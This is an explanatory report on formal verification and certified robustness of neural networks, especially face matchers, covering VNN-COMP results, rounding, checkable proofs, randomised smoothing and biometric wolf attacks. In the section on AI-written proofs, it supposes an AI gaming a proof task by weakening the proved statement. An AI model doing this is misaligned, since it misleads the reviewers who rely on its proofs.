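Each competition problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, often between 20 seconds and a few minutes. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150 points and an undecided problem earns nothing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. A year later, the competition had grown to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks.

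α,β-CROWN, the winner, solved 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track, Vibecheck solved 92% and PyRAT 79%. Nearly a third of those problems come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 weights. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN solved 91%. The table gives its results on seven of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights | Input values | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided or wrong |
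|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| ViT (small pictures) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (small pictures) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
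| VGGNet16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty. The largest network, VGGNet16, has almost 2,000 times as many weights as the vision transformers (ViT), yet the winner solved all of VGGNet16's problems. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's units in a fixed state. Transformers also use more complicated non-linear functions than ReLU. The share of problems solved also depends on how the problems were selected, because the designers of the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT benchmarks removed those that a simple method could prove.

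A face network has tens of millions of weights, and its aligned input picture has 37,632 colour values. Both figures are well below those for VGGNet16, so size alone does not rule out a proof about a face matcher. But the VGGNet16 benchmark has only 18 problems, and they concern which label in a list scores highest. A matcher's property involves all 512 numbers of an embedding, and the two-image version involves two networks and products of their outputs.

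Ladner and colleagues have not yet described smart_turn_multimodal_2026, one of the new benchmarks, so its exact subject is unclear. A complete proof for a face network of the size used in products would go beyond anything they describe.

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer in the main track that the organisers counted as wrong. Wrong answers included missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false claims of proof. Agate had 955, mainly because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10. The winner had one, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches rarely find them.

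The counts probably miss some errors. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they accept a claim that a property holds unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, bases such claims on samples of the network's outputs. Its developer describes these claims as "high-confidence but unsound", yet 204 of them counted as solved problems. On the ViT benchmark, ACT claimed to have proved all 200 properties and received full points, while the winner proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed most of the problems for which they could find counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's score therefore does not show whether it found a better method or has a bug.

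### Proofs about real numbers and programs that round

A proof may assume exact real numbers, but devices use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. Because of rounding, even the order of operations can change the result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two devices computed the same similarity score in these two ways, and a match required a score above 0.6, only the first would declare a match. Graphics processors often add numbers in a different order from ordinary processors, so two devices can disagree even with identical weights and an identical picture.

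The competition's organisers faced this problem when checking counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample that violated the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. Since 2026, the input must meet its limits exactly. The organisers run it through one fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output misses the required range by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

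Tools can therefore still contradict each other, and this happened at least once. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems, α,β-CROWN claimed 34 proofs, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each submitted counterexamples to 17 problems. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property was both "proved" and "disproved". No tool lost points, so under the rules the disputed counterexamples must have been within the tolerance.

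Roy and colleagues want whoever writes a query to choose explicitly between floating-point and real types. If the inputs and outputs have a floating-point type, the answer must hold for floating-point arithmetic. If they have the type "real", the writer accepts that the result may not hold exactly on the device. Roy and colleagues kept the "real" option because many existing solvers would otherwise fail to comply with the standard. The exact meaning of a query still depends on ONNX, the loosely documented exchange format. A working group has been preparing a formal definition of part of ONNX since 2024 but has announced no release date.

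One practical way to allow for rounding error is to prove a slightly stronger property than the product needs. If the threshold is 0.6 and engineers can show that rounding never shifts a score by more than 0.001, a proof that the exact score stays above 0.601 also guarantees that the device's score stays above 0.6. They still have to establish the rounding limit for the actual software and hardware.

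Phones often store weights with fewer bits, and this compression widens the gap. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, describe a tool that can prove properties for every set of weights within a given range. In a test on a handwritten-digit network, they let all the weights in one layer vary by an amount corresponding to 8-bit rounding. The tool proved that the network's answer stayed correct for 69 of 100 images, compared with 13 for an earlier method. The tool does not yet model the low-precision arithmetic that a compressed network uses when it runs.

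### Proofs that a second program can check

Solvers also use floating-point numbers internally and contain bugs, so their answers can be wrong. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but when a solver reports that none exists, the user has to trust it. Isac and colleagues addressed this by making a solver called Marabou record a proof that a much simpler program can check.

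The tiny network from earlier shows how this works. Suppose someone claims that a counterexample exists, with y at least 0.3. In the half where x is at most 0.5, the first unit is inactive, so y = 1 − 2x. Now consider this sum:

2(x − 0.4) + (y − 0.3) − (y + 2x − 1) = −0.1

The first bracket cannot be negative, because x is at least 0.4. The second cannot be negative in a counterexample, and the third is zero because y = 1 − 2x. The left side is therefore zero or more, but the right side is −0.1, which is impossible. In the other half, y = 2x − 1, and a similar sum also gives −0.1:

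2(0.6 − x) + (y − 0.3) − (y − 2x + 1) = −0.1

The proof consists of the split and the multipliers for each half, here 2, 1 and −1. Finding good splits and multipliers may take a long search, but checking them takes only arithmetic. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. For a larger network, the splits form a tree, and every branch ends in its own list of multipliers. On the ACAS Xu networks, recording these proofs made Marabou 5.7% slower on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the problem.

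The original checker was an ordinary C++ program, which might contain errors. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a system for both running programs and proving theorems about them. The new checker uses exact arithmetic. They proved that if it accepts a proof, the query has no solution. Part of the argument shows that the two branches of every split together cover all the possibilities, so no counterexample can fall outside both.

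Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on 456 proofs about two small networks, one with 137 ReLU units and one with 32. It accepted every proof but took about 25 to 27 seconds on average, compared with 5 to 6 seconds for Marabou to solve the problem. The C++ checker took a few hundredths of a second or less. Some of the delay comes from simple data structures that the researchers expect to improve. They also switched off some of Marabou's optimisations and left out proofs larger than 5 megabytes. Both networks are tiny compared with a face network, so the results do not show whether the method would be practical for a matcher.

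Checked proofs protect users from errors inside the solver, including rounding errors. The theorem still concerns a network that computes with exact real numbers, so it may not hold for the device, which rounds its results. A checked proof also does not show that the solver received the right weights or property.

The competition does not yet require such proofs, though its organisers call this a long-term goal. Requiring them would settle cases like ACT's 200 claims, since each claim would earn credit only if the checker accepted its proof.

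### Fairness as a formal property

Tumlin and colleagues include two definitions of fairness in NNV3. Counterfactual fairness requires the network's decision to stay the same if only a sensitive attribute, such as a person's sex, changes. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for people whose other details also differ slightly.

They tested both on two small networks trained on US census data, one with 24 hidden units and one with 50. The tool proved counterfactual fairness for 89% of the people tested on the smaller network and 87% on the larger. When the other details could also change, the share fell as the permitted change grew, to 22% on the smaller network and 27% on the larger at the largest radius, 0.10. The average time per person on the larger network rose from under a second to 99 seconds. The score counts only successful proofs, so people without one are not necessarily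 treated unfairly.

These definitions work for a table of census answers because the sensitive attribute has its own column, so the solver can change that entry and leave the rest alone. A photograph has no single value for sex, age or skin tone. Each of these traits affects many pixels, which also depend on the shape of the face and the lighting. An image generator could produce a changed version of a face, but the proof would then depend on whether the generator had altered only the intended trait.

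People usually call a matcher biased when it has a demographic differential, meaning that its error rates differ between groups. For example, it might wrongly accept strangers more often among older women than among young men. NNV3's current properties do not cover such differences, although its developers plan to add fairness between groups. Even then, a solver would need a description of the groups and of how often different images occur. As with robustness, a network that gave everyone the same answer would satisfy both current definitions.

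For networks too large for an exact proof, NNV3 offers a statistical mode. It runs the network on thousands of random inputs from the region and computes a range that should contain nearly all the outputs. In a test on an object detector, the tool used 9,230 samples for each property. With at least 99.9% confidence, a new random input has at least a 99.9% chance of giving an output in the computed range. This guarantee gives little assurance against an attacker, who would look for the remaining 0.1% instead of choosing inputs at random.

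### What AI-written proofs would change

Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, was largely the work of an AI system. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University developed it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It scored 2,279 points in the main track, compared with the winner's 2,344, and none of its answers counted as wrong. The winner builds on a long series of research papers by a large team.

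If AI can produce a competitive solver this quickly, people may end up relying on verification software that nobody has read closely. Vibecheck's clean record is encouraging, but the way the competition treats claims of proof makes it inconclusive. A small, verified proof checker would help more than a code review, because it accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones whether a person or an AI wrote the solver.

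The same reasoning applies to proofs about ordinary software. Writing them has been slow, skilled work. One central theorem about the Imandra checker, with its supporting lemmas, took nearly 200 lines. If AI could write such proofs with little human effort, developers could verify much more of a biometric system. They could prove that the program applies the weights as the model file specifies, that rounding stays within a stated limit, and that the device never releases a stored embedding. The AI's mistakes would waste computing time but would not weaken the result, as long as the checker is sound.

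People would still have to read the statement that the AI had proved, because a checker confirms only that the proof matches the statement, not that the statement is useful. An AI told to produce a successful proof could shrink the permitted pixel change until the property became easy to prove, or prove it for a threshold that the product does not use. For access control, a reviewer can compare the statement with a written requirement, but no such requirement exists for deciding whether two photographs show the same person, and making proofs easier to produce does not provide one.

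## Certified limits on small changes to a face image

None of the solver proofs described so far covers a face matcher as large as those used in products. Randomised smoothing avoids the size problem because it doesn't analyse the network's weights. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, runs the network on each copy and averages the results. This average can be proved to change only slowly as the picture changes. The proof gives a certified radius, which is the amount the picture can change without changing the decision.

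Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, used this method on three public face matchers, ArcFace and two versions of FaceNet. They certified very few decisions and concluded that the matchers are extremely vulnerable. Their attacks support a milder version of that claim, but the small number of certified decisions is not evidence for it.

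### Averaging over noisy copies

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) turn any classifier that gives each picture one label into a smoothed classifier. They make noisy copies of the picture by adding to each pixel value an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.25 corresponds to about 64 grey levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the original classifier gives most often to the noisy copies.

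Suppose the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up has probability p_B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label after every change shorter than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.99 becomes about 2.33. With only two labels, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ is 0.25 and 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, the certified radius is about 0.58.

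The formula works because a change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the shares of the labels cannot change much. Cohen and colleagues showed that a given shift reduces the winning share most for a classifier whose boundary between two labels is flat and at right angles to the shift. Even for that classifier, the winning share stays above one half until the shift reaches σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The argument uses nothing about the network except p_A, so it applies to a network of any size.

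A change of length 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255 grey levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues correctly classified and certified 49% of test pictures at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3.0. Larger radii need more noise, which lowers accuracy. Before any certification, the smoothed classifier's accuracy fell from 67% at a noise level of σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

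Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so the method estimates it from random samples, with a small chance of error, often one in a thousand. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A at 99.9% confidence is only 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 3.2σ.

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, points out that the certificate applies to the smoothed classifier. A phone that runs the original network once per photograph therefore gets no guarantee. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that smoothed classifiers tend to perform poorly when the original network cannot cope with noise. Developers therefore usually train the network on noisy pictures first, as Cohen and colleagues did.

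### A certified radius for embeddings

A face network produces an embedding, for which there is no most common label. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, solved this for networks whose embeddings all have length 1. Their smoothed embedding g(x) is the average of the embeddings of all noisy copies of the picture x. They proved that it never moves more than L times as far as the picture does:

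‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖, where L = √(2 / (πσ²))

The proof bounds how fast g changes when the picture moves in any one direction. This rate is the average, over the noisy copies, of each embedding times the component of its noise in that direction, divided by σ². Every embedding has length 1, so the rate is at most the average size of that component divided by σ². The component is normally distributed, so its average size is σ√(2/π), and dividing by σ² gives L. This limit does not depend on the number of pixels or the number of values in the embedding.

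Now suppose a matcher accepts a picture if the distance from g(x) to a fixed reference r is below a threshold τ, and this picture passes with a margin m, so that the distance is τ − m. By the triangle inequality,

‖g(x′) − r‖ ≤ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖ + ‖g(x) − r‖ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖ + τ − m

The right side stays below τ as long as the change is shorter than m/L, so m/L is a certified radius. By the same argument, a stranger at distance τ + m stays rejected under any change shorter than m/L. If the reference photograph can also change and the system smooths its embedding too, the margin m has to cover the movement of both embeddings.

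With σ = 0.25 and m = 0.3, L is about 3.19 and the certified radius is about 0.094. A margin of 0.3 is comfortable. Between embeddings of length 1, a similarity score of 0.35 corresponds to a distance of about 1.14, so at that threshold a picture with this margin would score about 0.65. (An average of embeddings is usually shorter than 1, so developers would have to set the threshold again after smoothing.)

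The radius is still tiny. A change of length 0.094, spread evenly over the 37,632 colour values of an aligned face picture, alters each value by about an eighth of a grey level. Image files usually store whole levels, so the certificate covers a change of one level in about 570 of the values, or 24 levels in a single value. Two photographs taken a moment apart would almost certainly differ by more.

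Taking a vote over noisy copies of the image can certify a larger radius. For a fixed reference, a matcher is a classifier with two labels, match and non-match, so the formula from Cohen and colleagues applies directly. If 99% of the noisy copies match, the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.58, about six times that of the embedding method. The embedding method assumes the steepest possible change everywhere, which a near-unanimous vote rules out. Even a unanimous vote of 10,000 copies gives a radius of only 0.80, or about one grey level per value. The embedding method is more convenient for searching a database, because the system stores one averaged embedding per photograph and compares it once with each reference.

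### Sampling error and computing time

The averaged embedding must also be estimated from samples, and the sampling error reduces the margin. The same limit L applies to the average similarity score with a reference of length 1, so the effect is easy to calculate. Individual scores lie between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result that Pautov and colleagues also use, bounds the error of the average score. The table assumes σ = 0.25, a measured margin of 0.3 in the average score and 99.9% confidence. The last column gives the average time Pautov and colleagues needed to certify one picture on a graphics processor.

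| Noisy copies | Possible sampling error | Margin left | Certified radius | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.118 | 0.182 | 0.057 | 0.04 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.037 | 0.263 | 0.082 | 0.5 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.012 | 0.288 | 0.090 | 4.7 seconds |

Those times are for a network with four convolutional layers and photographs of birds. Face networks are much slower. In *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification*, Ozturk, Bhatta and colleagues (2025) report that an ArcFace network takes 0.11 seconds to compare two pictures on an ordinary processor. At that speed, 10,000 noisy copies of one picture would take about nine minutes. A graphics processor would shorten this, but a border gate would still have to do thousands of times its present work for each traveller.

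Pautov and colleagues tested their method on pictures of birds and other objects, not faces. The method assigned each picture to the nearest of several references, but gave no answer for 1.2% to 3.8% of the pictures because the samples could not separate the two nearest references. The printed formula for the distance from an embedding to the boundary between two references also appears to contain a mistake. It should divide by the distance between the references, but both the formula and the pseudocode divide by the square of that distance. For references 0.5 apart, this would double the certified radius. The threshold version above does not use this formula.

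A certificate for the aligned picture also does not cover the detection and alignment that come before it. A small change to the camera frame could move the detected landmarks slightly, and the resulting crop could then differ from the original by far more than 0.094. Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, certified the box that a face detector draws around a face, but not the landmarks. Their method runs the detector on noisy copies of the image and looks for a box close to at least half of the others. On photographs of celebrities, they typically guaranteed that the box would overlap the original by at least 80% after changes of length up to 0.5.

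Centre smoothing also works on embeddings, including those compared by cosine, but the guarantee is loose. The certified limit is three times the spread found in the samples for an ordinary distance, and would be ten times the spread for cosine distance. A spread of 0.2 would therefore give a limit of 2, which is the largest value cosine distance can take, so the guarantee would rule nothing out.

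### Changing the face instead of the pixels

People are more likely to fail a face check because they have turned their heads, smiled, aged or put on glasses than because each pixel has changed by a fraction of a grey level. Such changes in appearance are very large when measured in pixels, so Pérez and colleagues measured them in the space of 512-number lists that StyleGAN, an image generator, turns into pictures of faces. Earlier research had found five directions in this space that mainly change pose, age, gender, smile or eyeglasses. Moving along those directions gives a new version of the face, described by five numbers instead of thousands of pixel values.

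The researchers had to decide how far a face could move and still show the same person. They looked at many generated pictures and set a limit for each direction by hand. A combination of changes δ₁ to δ₅ counts as preserving identity if

(δ₁/ε₁)² + (δ₂/ε₂)² + … + (δ₅/ε₅)² ≤ 1

where ε₁ to ε₅ are the five limits. A face can therefore reach the limit for one attribute only if the others stay unchanged. With limits of 0.5 for pose and 0.8 for smile, a pose change of 0.3 and a smile change of 0.48 give 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, which is allowed.

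They generated 100,000 faces, treated each as a separate person and attacked 5,000 of them. An attack succeeded if the matcher scored the altered face as more similar to someone else in the collection than to the original. Each attack took ten steps from each of ten random starting points, moving in the direction that most increased the matcher's error while staying within the limits. The table shows how often the matcher still identified the right person.

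| Attribute the attack could change | Limit | ArcFace | FaceNet trained on CASIA-WebFace | FaceNet trained on VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.5 | 99.4% | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| Age | 0.5 | 98.9% | 95.9% | 93.8% |
| Gender | 0.2 | 100% | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| Smile | 0.8 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 98.6% |
| Eyeglasses | 0.5 | 95.6% | 88.7% | 86.2% |
| All five together | combined | 84.9% | 76.9% | 71.0% |

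Eyeglasses had the largest effect on all three matchers. Pérez and colleagues suggest storing pictures of each person with and without glasses, or asking people to remove their glasses. The gender figures are harder to interpret because gender had the smallest limit and the scales of the five directions are not comparable.

Accuracy under attack also fell as the collection grew, from around 85% with 5,000 faces to around 70% with a million. The test used no threshold and had only one original picture per person, so it does not give an FMR or FNMR for a phone or a border gate.

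To compute the certificates, the researchers added noise to the five attributes, not the pixels. They used 100 random versions of each face to find the matcher's most common answer and 10,000 more to estimate how common it was, with 99.9% confidence. Certifying 500 people with one matcher at one noise level took about five million generated faces. A successful certificate covers every combination of the five changes within a certain distance, including those that were never generated.

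The paper plots the share of people whom the matcher both recognised and certified at each distance, and calls this share "remarkably low" within the limits for preserving identity. In the paper's view, this demonstrates that stronger attacks could fool the matchers and is evidence that they are extremely vulnerable to simple changes.

### Why a missing certificate is not a counterexample

Randomised smoothing can prove that no harmful change exists within a radius, but not that one exists beyond it. Cohen and colleagues state that conservative methods of this kind may fail to certify an image even when no harmful change exists. Their formula gives the largest radius that can be proved from p_A and p_B alone, so some classifier with those probabilities fails just beyond it, but the one under test may not.

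The certified system also differs from the ones that Pérez and colleagues attacked. It is a smoothed matcher that averages over thousands of versions of a face, whereas they attacked the published matchers, each of which processes one picture. A weak guarantee for the smoothed matcher therefore proves nothing about how a published matcher handles any particular picture.

The choice of noise may explain much of the poor result. In one setting, the standard deviation of the noise for each attribute equals that attribute's limit. With five attributes, about 96% of the random faces then fall outside the region the researchers judged to preserve identity. To certify the whole region, the matcher would have to recognise at least 84% of the random faces as the original person. It could therefore be right about every face inside the region and still get no certificate, because it rejected many faces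 outside the region that looked like someone else. Halving the noise puts about 45% of the random faces inside the region but raises the required share to 97.7%.

The attacks give better evidence of weakness because they produced actual pictures that fooled the matchers. At the published settings, they succeeded against 753 of the 5,000 people for ArcFace, 1,154 for the first FaceNet and 1,449 for the second. Stronger attacks on ArcFace, with 20 starting points and 20 steps, lowered its accuracy slightly further, to 83.0%. This is an upper limit on its accuracy against the best possible attack, since a better search might find more failures. Another attack method, which looked for the smallest change that would fool the matcher, found only 3 successful changes within the limits for ArcFace, so using that method alone would have made ArcFace seem almost perfectly robust.

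Roughly one person in six was therefore open to attack in a collection of 100,000 generated faces. Some of those cases may not be fair tests, because the researchers found that the generator distorted some faces, handled children badly, and could change other attributes when asked to change one. The researchers also set the limits using their own judgement of what still looks like the same person, so a certificate for generated faces depends on both that judgement and the quality of the generator.

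More recent work, such as *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), continues to extend smoothing to changes in what a picture shows.

### Proofs along a path of generated faces

An exact answer is much easier to reach when the check covers only a single path. In *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020) converted a photograph of a face and its mirror image into short lists of numbers and drew a straight line between the two lists. A generator turned the points on this line into pictures of a head turning from one side to the other. They then checked whether a second network, which detects 40 attributes such as baldness or youth, gave the same answers along the entire path.

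The verifier, ApproxLine, follows the line through both networks. In a network built from ReLU units, a straight line bends only where a unit switches between active and inactive, so the line becomes a chain of straight pieces. The number of pieces can grow very quickly, so ApproxLine replaces groups of short neighbouring ones with boxes that contain them. This loses some precision but never omits a picture. Methods that enclose the whole path in one convex region, a shape without dents or gaps, do badly here because the region also contains the pixel-by-pixel average of the two end pictures, a blurred double face that the generator never produces.

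For the turning head, the verifier proved that at least 32 of the 40 attributes stayed the same at every point. In another test, the path gradually added a moustache to a face, and 30 of the 40 attributes provably stayed the same. These proofs involve no random sampling, so they hold with certainty for the networks as modelled.

ApproxLine can also show that a property fails. For the attribute "no beard", it proved that the detector gives the original answer on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the moustache path. The upper limit means the answer changes on at least 16.4% of the path. Randomised smoothing gave Pérez and colleagues no such upper limit, so they could not tell whether a property failed or the method was too weak to prove it.

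Mirman and colleagues checked attribute detectors, but the same approach could in principle check whether an embedding stays close enough to a reference. Their two networks had about 99,000 units in total and produced images of 64 by 64 pixels, so a full-size face matcher would be harder to check. Pérez and colleagues also allowed five attributes to vary in any combination, and a single path through that space misses nearly all of those combinations.

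### Stickers and other patches

A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a limit on the total length of a change does not describe it well. A sticker that covers 14 by 14 pixels and changes each colour value there by half its range produces a change of length about 12, more than 100 times the certified radius of 0.094. A patch certificate instead limits the area that can change.

Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, divide a picture into small groups of pixels and let an attacker change a fixed number of them. Checking every position of the changes separately would be slow, so they treat the position as an unknown in a single optimisation problem and simplify that problem. The simplified version allows every change the original allows and some others, so a proof for it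 also holds for the original.

The best new method verified 91% of 100 test pictures on a small network trained to resist attacks, compared with at most 70% for earlier methods. Part of the difference arises because the earlier methods allowed changes across the whole picture, which made robustness harder to prove. On a larger, normally trained network, two of the earlier methods verified 84% and the new one 69%. All the pictures were handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. In the main comparison, the attacker could change one group of four pixels by a total length of at most 0.02 to 0.30, depending on the network. A limit of 0.10 allows a change of about 13 grey levels per pixel if spread evenly, much less than a real sticker could cause.

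Nakagawa and colleagues also describe earlier defences that change how the classifier works, some by dividing the picture into regions. Dividing the picture can make a matcher's certificate much simpler. If the matcher scores each small window of the face separately and averages the scores, a sticker can affect only the scores of the windows it touches.

Ozturk and colleagues built a matcher of this general type to make its decisions easier to explain. In one of their designs, they trained separate networks on windows of 28 by 28 pixels that start every 14 pixels in each direction. The final score is a weighted sum of the scores from the resulting 49 windows. They did not derive any certificates, but a simplified version of this design shows how a certificate would work.

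Suppose all 49 windows have equal weight and each score lies between −1 and 1. A sticker of 14 by 14 pixels touches at most nine windows. If a genuine comparison scores 0.6 in every window, the worst sticker lowers nine scores to −1 and the average to about 0.31. If a stranger scores 0 in every window, the worst sticker raises nine scores to 1 and the average to about 0.18. At a threshold of 0.25, no sticker of this size can change either decision.

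This guarantee needs no noise or solver, and it holds for any change to the covered pixels. It assumes that the sticker doesn't change the alignment of the face, and it disappears quickly as the covered area grows. Glasses 70 pixels wide and 20 high could touch 28 of the 49 windows, enough to reverse both decisions in the worst case.

Using separate 28-pixel windows reduced average accuracy across seven benchmarks to 93.1%, compared with 95.1% for an ArcFace network that processes the whole face. Ozturk and colleagues closed this gap with a second design, which averages the window embeddings and compares every window in one picture with every window in the other. However, those embeddings have no fixed length, so the embedding of a window covered by a sticker could outweigh all the others. To certify this design against patches, a developer would first have to limit the embeddings' lengths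 and then measure the remaining accuracy.

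## Inputs that a matcher accepts although no user resembles them

A certified radius covers only inputs close to one photograph, not the rest of the acceptance region, which is the set of all inputs that the matcher would accept as a given user. Some of those inputs may not look like the user, or like anyone. The FMR doesn't account for them either, because it is measured only on real people's samples. An attacker who can send data straight to the matcher can submit anything.

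In *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020) tried the simplest attack of this kind, sending random numbers to 16 biometric systems and counting how often each accepted them. One system wrongly accepted 3% of other people's samples but 78% of the random inputs.

### Why a low error rate allows a large acceptance region

Suppose a system describes each sample by two features, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Every sample is then a point in a square with an area of 1. In the owner's samples, both features lie between 0.7 and 0.8. In everyone else's, both lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Here are two possible rules:

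- Accept the sample if its two features add up to more than 1.
- Accept the sample if it lies within 0.1 of the point (0.75, 0.75).

Both rules accept all of the owner's samples and nobody else's, so both have an FMR and an FNMR of zero. But the sum rule accepts half of the square, while the distance rule accepts a circle with an area of about 0.03. An attacker who submits random points needs two attempts on average to get past the sum rule and 32 to get past the distance rule. Both rules give the same results in a test with real people, because all their samples lie in two patches that cover 5% of the square. Testing more people helps only if their samples fall outside those patches.

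With more features, real samples fill even less of the space. If a person's samples cover half the range of each feature, they fill a quarter of a two-feature space but less than one part in 10^154 of a 512-feature space. The sum rule would still accept half of the space if it were applied to only the first two features.

Training does not correct this, because it penalises a classifier only for mistakes on the training examples, not for how it labels the empty space. Zhao and colleagues confirmed with artificial data that the spread of the examples affects the size of the acceptance region. When one user's samples varied much more than everyone else's, that user's region grew to fill almost the whole space, while the error rates rose only slightly.

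### Sixteen systems and a million random vectors

The 16 systems covered four types of biometric data: gait (30 people), touchscreen swipes (35), faces (100) and voices (118). Zhao and colleagues computed face and voice embeddings with published networks, including FaceNet, and used hand-designed features for gait and swipes.

They then trained a small classifier for each person to distinguish that person's samples from everyone else's. They tried four kinds: a support vector machine (SVM) with a flat boundary between the two groups, an SVM with a curved boundary, a random forest (many simple decision trees that vote), and a neural network.

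The researchers compared the systems at or near the equal error rate, the point where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. To estimate the size of each acceptance region, they submitted a million random vectors and measured the share accepted. Each cell in the table shows the share of other people's samples accepted, followed by the share of random vectors accepted.

| Biometric data | Flat SVM | Curved SVM | Random forest | Neural network |
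|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 16% / 24% | 14% / 18% | 9% / 3% | 21.5% / 20% |
| Swipes | 32.5% / 49% | 26.5% / 41% | 21% / 23% | 32.5% / 30% |
| Faces | 5% / 15% | 4% / 1% | 3% / 78% | 9.5% / 10% |
| Voices | 3% / 8% | 2% / 0% | 4% / 1% | 11.5% / 8% |

Nine of the 16 systems accepted random vectors more often than other people's samples. Acceptance rates also varied widely between users. The random forest for voices accepted only 1% of random vectors on average, but one user's classifier accepted nearly all of them.

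The researchers removed most of the problem by generating random vectors for each user and adding them to the training data, labelled "not this user". The random forest for faces then accepted almost no random vectors. According to the paper's introduction, the acceptance region fell below the false positive rate (the share of other people's samples accepted) in 15 of the 16 systems. The results table shows 14, the exceptions being the flat SVMs for faces and voices. The extra training raised the false positive rate in only three systems, by at most five percentage points.

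Zhao and colleagues also gave FaceNet 100,000 pictures of randomly coloured pixels. The curved SVM for faces accepted 9% of these pictures, although it had accepted only 1% of random embeddings. FaceNet mapped the pictures to very similar embeddings, which filled a tiny part of the space, and for some users that part lay inside the acceptance region. The training noise almost never fell there, so it made little difference. Adding embeddings of random pictures to the training data lowered the acceptance rate to 3% or less in all the face systems. A complete product would probably reject such pictures anyway, because its face detector would not find a face.

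### How far this applies to face embeddings

The 78% figure does not apply to most current face matchers. It comes from small classifiers trained for each user on FaceNet's embeddings. Current matchers usually apply a threshold to the cosine score instead, so they accept a cone of directions around the reference.

In two dimensions, a matcher with a cosine threshold of 0.35 accepts 39% of all directions. In 512 dimensions, it accepts less than one in a million billion, so an attacker's random embeddings will almost never be accepted. Zhao and colleagues also found that a cosine matcher's acceptance region was close to zero, although they tested the matcher only on artificial data and its equal error rate was higher than the classifiers'.

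A matcher with narrow cones can still be unsafe, because the embeddings of real faces are not spread evenly over all directions. If many people's embeddings lie close together, one well-chosen input can fall inside many of their cones at once.

### The worst input instead of the average one

Biometrics researchers call an input that matches many users a wolf. Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, proposed measuring a system by its strongest wolf. The wolf attack probability (WAP) is the highest chance that any single input matches a randomly chosen user:

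WAP = maximum, over all possible inputs, of the share of users that the input matches

The FMR averages the same share, but only over samples from real people. Suppose 99 out of 100 test subjects never match anyone else, and the remaining one matches 10% of users. The FMR is 0.1%, but the WAP is at least 10%. If someone then builds an artificial fingerprint that matches 40% of users, the WAP is at least 40% and the FMR is still 0.1%.

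The WAP also limits how many users an attacker can match with several inputs. If no input matches more than 1% of users, five inputs together match at most 5%, and an attacker needs at least 100 inputs to match everyone.

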